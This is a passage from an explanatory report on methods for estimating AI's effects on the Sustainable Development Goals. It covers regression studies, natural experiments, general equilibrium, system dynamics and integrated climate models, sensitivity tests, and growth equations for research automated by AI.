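Li and colleagues estimate α₁ at 0.191, significant at the 1% level. Doubling AI is therefore associated with a score about 0.13 higher (0.191 × ln 2). This is a very large effect if the regression uses the same scale as the paper's maps, where no province scores above 0.668. They report significant gains for Goals 1, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12 and 13, with the largest effects on growth, industry and climate. Goal 2 (hunger) got worse, with a coefficient of −0.293, or −0.211 after adjusting for farm machinery, urbanisation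 and the mix of industries.

The main weakness is how they measure AI. They use industrial robots, many of which do repetitive work with little AI. They also had no count of the robots in each province, so they took the national number installed in each industry and divided it up according to provincial employment. With a single industry, the measure would be:

**ln AI(i,t) = ln(province's share of employment) + ln(national robots)**

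The national number is the same for every province in a given year, so η(t) removes it completely and leaves only employment. The regression would then test whether provinces with a growing share of the country's workers also had rising SDG scores, and robots would not affect the result. With several industries, the national robot figures still matter a little, because the measure assigns more robots to a province that specialises in cars than to one that specialises in textiles. But the measure contains no direct information about AI use in the province.

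This makes reverse causation a serious possibility. Workers move to provinces where jobs, schools and hospitals are improving, so progress on the goals could raise the "AI" measure. Li and colleagues found a larger coefficient (0.233) when they used the measure from two years earlier, and interpreted this as a sign that the benefits accumulate. But a province that grows steadily for a decade would produce the same pattern.

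Among several other versions of the model, one that counted AI companies instead of robots also gave a positive result, though rich provinces have more of both. Another gave every indicator equal weight, which cut the coefficient from 0.191 to 0.080. The original weighting gives more weight to indicators that differ most between provinces, so much of the apparent effect may come from that weighting.

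Holding economic development constant also removes some indirect effects from the estimate, such as any reduction in poverty that comes from AI making a province richer. Leaving economic development out of the model is no better, because rich provinces buy more technology anyway.

### Income, institutions and natural experiments

The same problem affects comparisons between countries. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) tested what predicts national AI adoption, using data from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The share of a country's work that AI could affect strongly predicted adoption by itself, but it added essentially nothing once the models included income and the share of white-collar jobs. The Milken Institute found that a score for the quality of institutions accounted for 72% of the differences in how many businesses used AI beyond a basic level, though its chart has only about 18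 data points.

Leaving income out of a regression produces an error of a known size:

**estimated effect of AI = true effect + (effect of income × extra income that goes with AI)**

Suppose AI has no effect on the SDG Index, but each doubling of income raises it by 5 points. If countries with 10 percentage points more AI users are typically twice as rich, the regression will show the extra AI use raising the index by 5 points. Differences in institutions can cause the same error. The index also includes internet use, so connecting villages to the internet raises a country's score and also makes AI available.

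A natural experiment avoids much of this, because an outside event changes access to AI for reasons unrelated to a country's progress. Suppose a health chatbot starts to work well in one of a country's two main languages. Over the next two years, child vaccination rises from 60% to 66% where people speak that language and from 61% to 64% elsewhere. The estimated effect is 6 − 3 = 3 percentage points. The estimate is valid only if vaccination would otherwise have risen equally in both areas, which researchers can partly check by comparing trends in earlier years.

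Li and colleagues tried something similar, using the density of fibre-optic cables to predict AI. This more than tripled the estimate, to 0.659. But they acknowledge that people also use the cables for online lessons, banking and medical advice, so they describe their result as a strong association rather than proof of cause. *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (Hjort and Poulsen, 2019) used a better design to study an earlier technology. It compared places before and after undersea cables reached the coast, and found large gains in employment across 12 countries. Nobody has an equivalent result for AI and the SDG Index.

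### General equilibrium models

A natural experiment measures one link in a chain of effects. Computable general equilibrium models, which produced the OECD and IMF growth estimates, calculate how changes in many links affect each other through prices.

These models usually represent AI as higher productivity. For example, in an invented economy with two products, food and services, everyone earns the same wage and households spend fixed shares of their income on each product. If AI lets service workers produce 10% more, competition cuts the price of services by about 9%, while food costs the same. A household that spends a share s of its income on services can then afford 1.1ˢ times as much. The gain is 7.9% for a rich household that spends 80% of its income on services, and 1.9% for a poor household that spends 20%.

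A model with one average household would not show this difference. UNDP's *From Poverty to Prosperity and Well-Being* (2026) introduces a model of 125 countries with five households in each, one for each fifth of the income distribution. It separates skilled from unskilled workers and women from men, and it can estimate poverty rates. A user could represent AI by raising productivity across the whole economy or in particular industries. The model does not yet include emissions or change over time, though UNDP plans to add both.

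Models can also represent AI as a fall in the labour share, as software and machines take over workers' tasks. Lennox and Dixon (2026) modelled this for individual occupations in *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI*. Clerical, administrative and sales workers lost most, while most manual occupations gained. Wage changes had little relation to an occupation's initial pay, so the growing share of income going to owners of capital may matter more for inequality.

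The most relevant recent modelling for energy is by Will Alpine, Nathan Geldner, Holly Alpine and Maksym Chepeliev, who used a model of the world economy to trace AI's productivity gains through energy markets, as described in Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026). Across 64 scenarios, higher productivity in fossil fuels raised carbon emissions by roughly 1% to 5%. Emissions fell only where AI did little for fossil fuel producers. They conclude that AI would "increase the carbon intensity of the global economy" without policies to steer it, in a passage quoted by the journalist Elizabeth Greenberg.

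1% to 5% of today's 38.1 billion tonnes a year is 0.4 to 1.9 billion tonnes, close to the range the Alpines have given for AI in oil and gas. The model addresses one objection to that range by letting other producers cut back when the price falls. How much more productive AI makes an oil company is an input to the model, so the model can't be used to estimate it.

These models keep the accounts consistent, so every sale has a buyer and workers who move to one industry have to leave another. But many versions assume that displaced workers find jobs, and they provide little information about goals without a market price, such as peace or the survival of species.

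### Stocks, flows and feedback

System dynamics models are better suited to slow change. They track stocks, such as the number of trained nurses, and the flows that fill or drain them:

**stock next year = stock this year + inflow − outflow**

Suppose a country has 10 million workers, and each year 250,000 young people replace 250,000 retirees. From 2028, AI tutoring makes every new worker 10% more productive. By the end of 2030, only 7.5% of the workforce has had the tutoring, so average productivity is 0.75% higher. It takes 40 years for the average to rise by the full 10%. A model without stocks could easily show the whole gain at once.

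Feedback can then strengthen or weaken the change. More productive workers pay more tax, which can fund better schools and raise productivity further. Higher output can also increase air pollution, which makes people ill and lowers productivity.

The best-known model of this kind is iSDG, which the Millennium Institute built to help governments plan. It covers all 17 goals in about 30 linked sectors. AI could be modelled as a change in productivity, in the energy needed for each unit of output, or in government effectiveness, for instance if the same health budget treated more patients. *Harvesting synergy from sustainable development goal interactions* (Pedercini et al., 2019) used iSDG to estimate how much policies strengthen each other's effects. These gains made up 7% of overall performance on the goals in Côte d'Ivoire, 2% in Senegal and 0.7% in Malawi. The study did not include AI,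 but its results suggest that the links between goals depend heavily on the country.

Nahar (2024) used system dynamics to forecast how AI-based innovation would affect the goals in different countries. This comes closer than most work to simulating the whole, though it predates AI agents that can carry out long tasks.

A more recent simulation used En-ROADS, a climate model that anyone can run online. According to MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?*, emissions from AI and data centres would add perhaps 0.1°C of warming by 2100, and making AI more efficient would barely change that. The article reports that indirect effects, such as faster economic growth, could be much larger. The researchers considered a case in which AI eventually raises world output by 25%.

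A rough calculation, separate from En-ROADS, shows why. If output were 25% higher for 50 years, energy use would be 17.5% higher, based on the IEA's estimate that energy use rises by 0.7% for each extra 1% of output. If emissions otherwise stayed at today's level, that would add about 330 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Climate scientists expect roughly 0.45°C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes, so the extra warming would be about 0.15°C. Cleaner energy would reduce both this figure and the direct one.

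The equations in a system dynamics model are often easy to explain, but researchers have to choose the strength of each feedback, sometimes with little evidence. Prices may also play a smaller role than in a general equilibrium model.

### Integrated models and climate scenarios

Integrated models combine several of these parts. International Futures, from the University of Denver, links population, education, health, farming, energy, the economy and government in 186 countries. Hughes (2025), in *Analysis of Integrated Global SDG Pursuit*, applied it to all 17 goals and names three difficulties: covering enough issues in enough detail, turning vague goals into numbers, and deciding exactly what a scenario changes. The third is especially hard for AI scenarios, because modellers must convert "wide adoption" into a specific input, such as 0.3 percentage points of extra productivity growth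 in services.

The Pardee Center's *Pardee Explores Methods for Forecasting Artificial Intelligence* announced exploratory work on adding AI to International Futures. *Sustainable Development Goal Attainment in the Wake of COVID-19* uses the same model to compare the expected path with two other scenarios, one in which the pandemic never happened and one in which governments make a large push towards the goals. It gives results for poverty, malnutrition and human development. A study of AI could use the same design, with a "No AI" scenario in place of "No COVID-19". Recent data already include some effects of AI, however, so researchers would first have to remove these.

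Climate researchers use integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy, land and climate. Many start from the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, five storylines about population, education, income and technology over this century. In a commentary summarised by SEI, researchers argue that AI could affect all of these drivers and that the pathways need to take better account of it. *Digitalisation and AI impacts on long-term climate targets* extends projections of data-centre demand to 2050 to match the pathways. It also argues that people use digital information mostly to save time, which speeds up the economy, and seldom to save energy.

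*Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* reports runs of an integrated assessment model that includes AI. The inputs were ranges for AI's effects up to 2040 that experts had agreed were plausible. Total carbon dioxide emissions up to 2040 ranged from 11% above a baseline without AI to 1.4% below it, depending on AI's growth and on policy. If baseline emissions stayed at today's level for 15 years, that would be between 63 billion tonnes more and 8 billion tonnes less. The largest increase is about eight times the largest reduction, but this partly reflects which effects the experts considered plausible.

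The table brings the runs together.

| Run | What AI changes | Main result | Goals it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD and IEA | Productivity by industry, then energy demand | Output 1.3% to 3.8% higher and energy demand 0.9% to 2.6% higher in 2035 | 7, 8, 13 |
| Lennox and Dixon | Productivity of individual tasks | Clerical and sales jobs lose, most manual jobs gain | 8, 10 |
| Alpine and colleagues | Productivity in fossil and clean energy | Emissions mostly 1% to 5% higher | 7, 13 |
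| En-ROADS | Data-centre demand and economic growth | About 0.1°C from AI's own emissions by 2100, possibly much more from growth | 8, 13 |
| *Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* | Expert ranges for AI's effects on energy and emissions | Total emissions to 2040 between 1.4% lower and 11% higher | 13 |

All five focus on growth, work, energy or climate. None gives a separate result for each of the 17 goals, so no 2025 or 2026 simulation here could replace the expert tallies.

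### What a run for the goals would require

A full simulation would need a baseline without AI, a path for adoption, the size and delay of each effect, and an assumption about what governments do with any extra revenue. Many of these numbers don't exist. Luna Carmeno and colleagues reviewed 768 studies of AI and well-being and found that only 28% were quantitative and more than half were purely conceptual.

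Even a very small model shows how much the choice of inputs matters. The hypothetical country from the earlier poverty calculation has an average income of $6 a day and a Gini coefficient of 0.40. Without AI, its income grows by 2% a year for ten years. In the first AI case, income at the end of that period is 2.7% higher than it would be without AI, as in the IMF's high scenario for low-income countries. In the second, AI also raises the Gini to 0.41 and moves some income from wages to lightly taxed profits, so government revenue falls from 15% of output to 14.7%. The poverty rates come from the same formula as before, and energy use again rises by 0.7% for each 1% of extra output.

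| Result after ten years | No AI | AI raises productivity | AI also shifts income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per day (Goal 8) | $7.31 | $7.51 | $7.51 |
| Poverty rate (Goal 1) | 20.3% | 19.3% | 20.5% |
| Energy use (Goals 7 and 13) | Baseline | +1.9% | +1.9% |
| Government revenue (Goal 17) | Baseline | +2.7% | +0.6% |

A researcher who modeled only productivity would report a benefit for Goal 1, but the small rise in inequality turns that benefit into a slight loss. A larger model would also trace how the extra revenue is spent, because a 2.7% increase can pay for clinics and teachers that a 0.6% increase can't.

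### Sensitivity, comparison and past data

A sensitivity test changes one of a model's assumptions to see how much the result changes. Lennox and Dixon found that the gain in output roughly doubled when they assumed "fatter tails" in AI's productivity gains, meaning that AI was extremely good at a few tasks. Assumptions about how easily firms substitute one input for another, which economists usually debate, mattered less.

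This is because firms can choose where to use AI. If AI costs exactly as much as a worker on every task, using it saves nothing. If it instead costs half as much as a worker on half the tasks and 50% more on the rest, its average cost is the same, but a firm that uses it only where it is cheaper saves 25%. A model that includes only AI's average ability would leave out this saving.

Researchers can also vary all the inputs at once, as He and colleagues did for American energy use, but the results still depend on the ranges they choose. In the IEA's cases, data-centre demand in 2035 ranges from 700 to 1,700 terawatt-hours. The IEA considers these its most reliable estimates of AI's effect on energy.

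Estimates of AI's effect on world output include nearly 4% over ten years in the IMF's high scenario, 7% over ten years from Goldman Sachs, and 12% to 13% by 2040 in the World Trade Organization's *World Trade Report 2025*. These estimates differ in method, period and assumptions about AI, so it is impossible to tell which difference matters most. Running every model with the same AI assumptions would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models' equations.

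The emissions results have opposite signs for a simpler reason: the two models describe different uses of AI, so neither result disproves the other. Stern and colleagues assumed that AI speeds up the spread of clean products and found large cuts in emissions. Alpine and colleagues assumed that it also helps fossil fuel companies and found increases.

The hardest test is to compare a model with what actually happened. A researcher could fit a model to SDG scores from 2000 to 2015, let it predict 2016 to 2024, and compare its errors with those of a simple forecast that continues each country's trend:

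**relative error = model's average error / trend forecast's average error**

If the model's average error is 2 points and the trend forecast's is 1.5, the ratio is 1.33, and the trend forecast was more accurate. A ratio below 1 is encouraging, but it mainly shows that the model works in ordinary years.

Economists have checked a few general equilibrium models in this way, with disappointing results. Timothy Kehoe (2005) compared three prominent forecasts of the North American Free Trade Agreement's effects with later trade data. The models had drastically underestimated the growth in trade and poorly predicted which industries would change most. A tariff agreement is also a much more familiar kind of change than AI.

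### AI that automates research and work

Most of these models rely on relationships from decades in which technology changed slowly and people did nearly all the research. The IEA cites stylised scenarios by Korinek and Suh (2024) in which output grows by 18% a year if artificial general intelligence emerges. After ten years, the economy would be 5.2 times as large. If energy use rose each year by the usual 0.7% for each 1% of economic growth, it would more than triple over the same period. There is little reason to trust that estimate, because nobody has seen an economy grow this fast.

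The equations for research may be an even greater problem. A common version is:

**growth rate of knowledge = c × R^λ × A^(φ − 1)**

R is the amount of research effort, A is the stock of knowledge, and c, λ (lambda) and φ (phi) are constants. When people do the research, R can grow only as fast as countries train researchers. If AI does the research, and more knowledge leads to proportionally more AI research, the growth rate of A depends on A^(λ + φ − 1).

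If λ is 0.5 and φ is 0.3, the exponent is −0.2, and each doubling of knowledge lowers the growth rate by 13%. If φ is instead 0.7, the exponent is +0.2, and each doubling raises the growth rate by 15%, so growth keeps accelerating. Researchers have to estimate φ from past discoveries made by humans, and a modest error could change the forecast from a temporary boost to explosive growth, or the reverse. A model that treats R as an outside input can't produce either result.

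There are also good reasons to keep the older models. Those with stocks and delays suit steps that stay slow even when research speeds up, such as clinical trials and the training of nurses. An economy in which AI does most office work still has to match the supply of steel and food to demand. Researchers can also enter much larger productivity gains, or let the labour share fall towards zero, without discarding the rest of the model.

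How well these models work depends on the target and the date. Access to clean water in 2030 depends mostly on pipes, pumps and budgets that already exist or soon will, so a model fitted to slow change could still be roughly right even if AI research accelerates sharply. But if AI can do most of the work that people are now paid for, raising productivity in the old equations won't be enough to project wages and growth in 2040. The model also needs equations for who owns the AI, how people without wages get an income, and how quickly AI improves itself.
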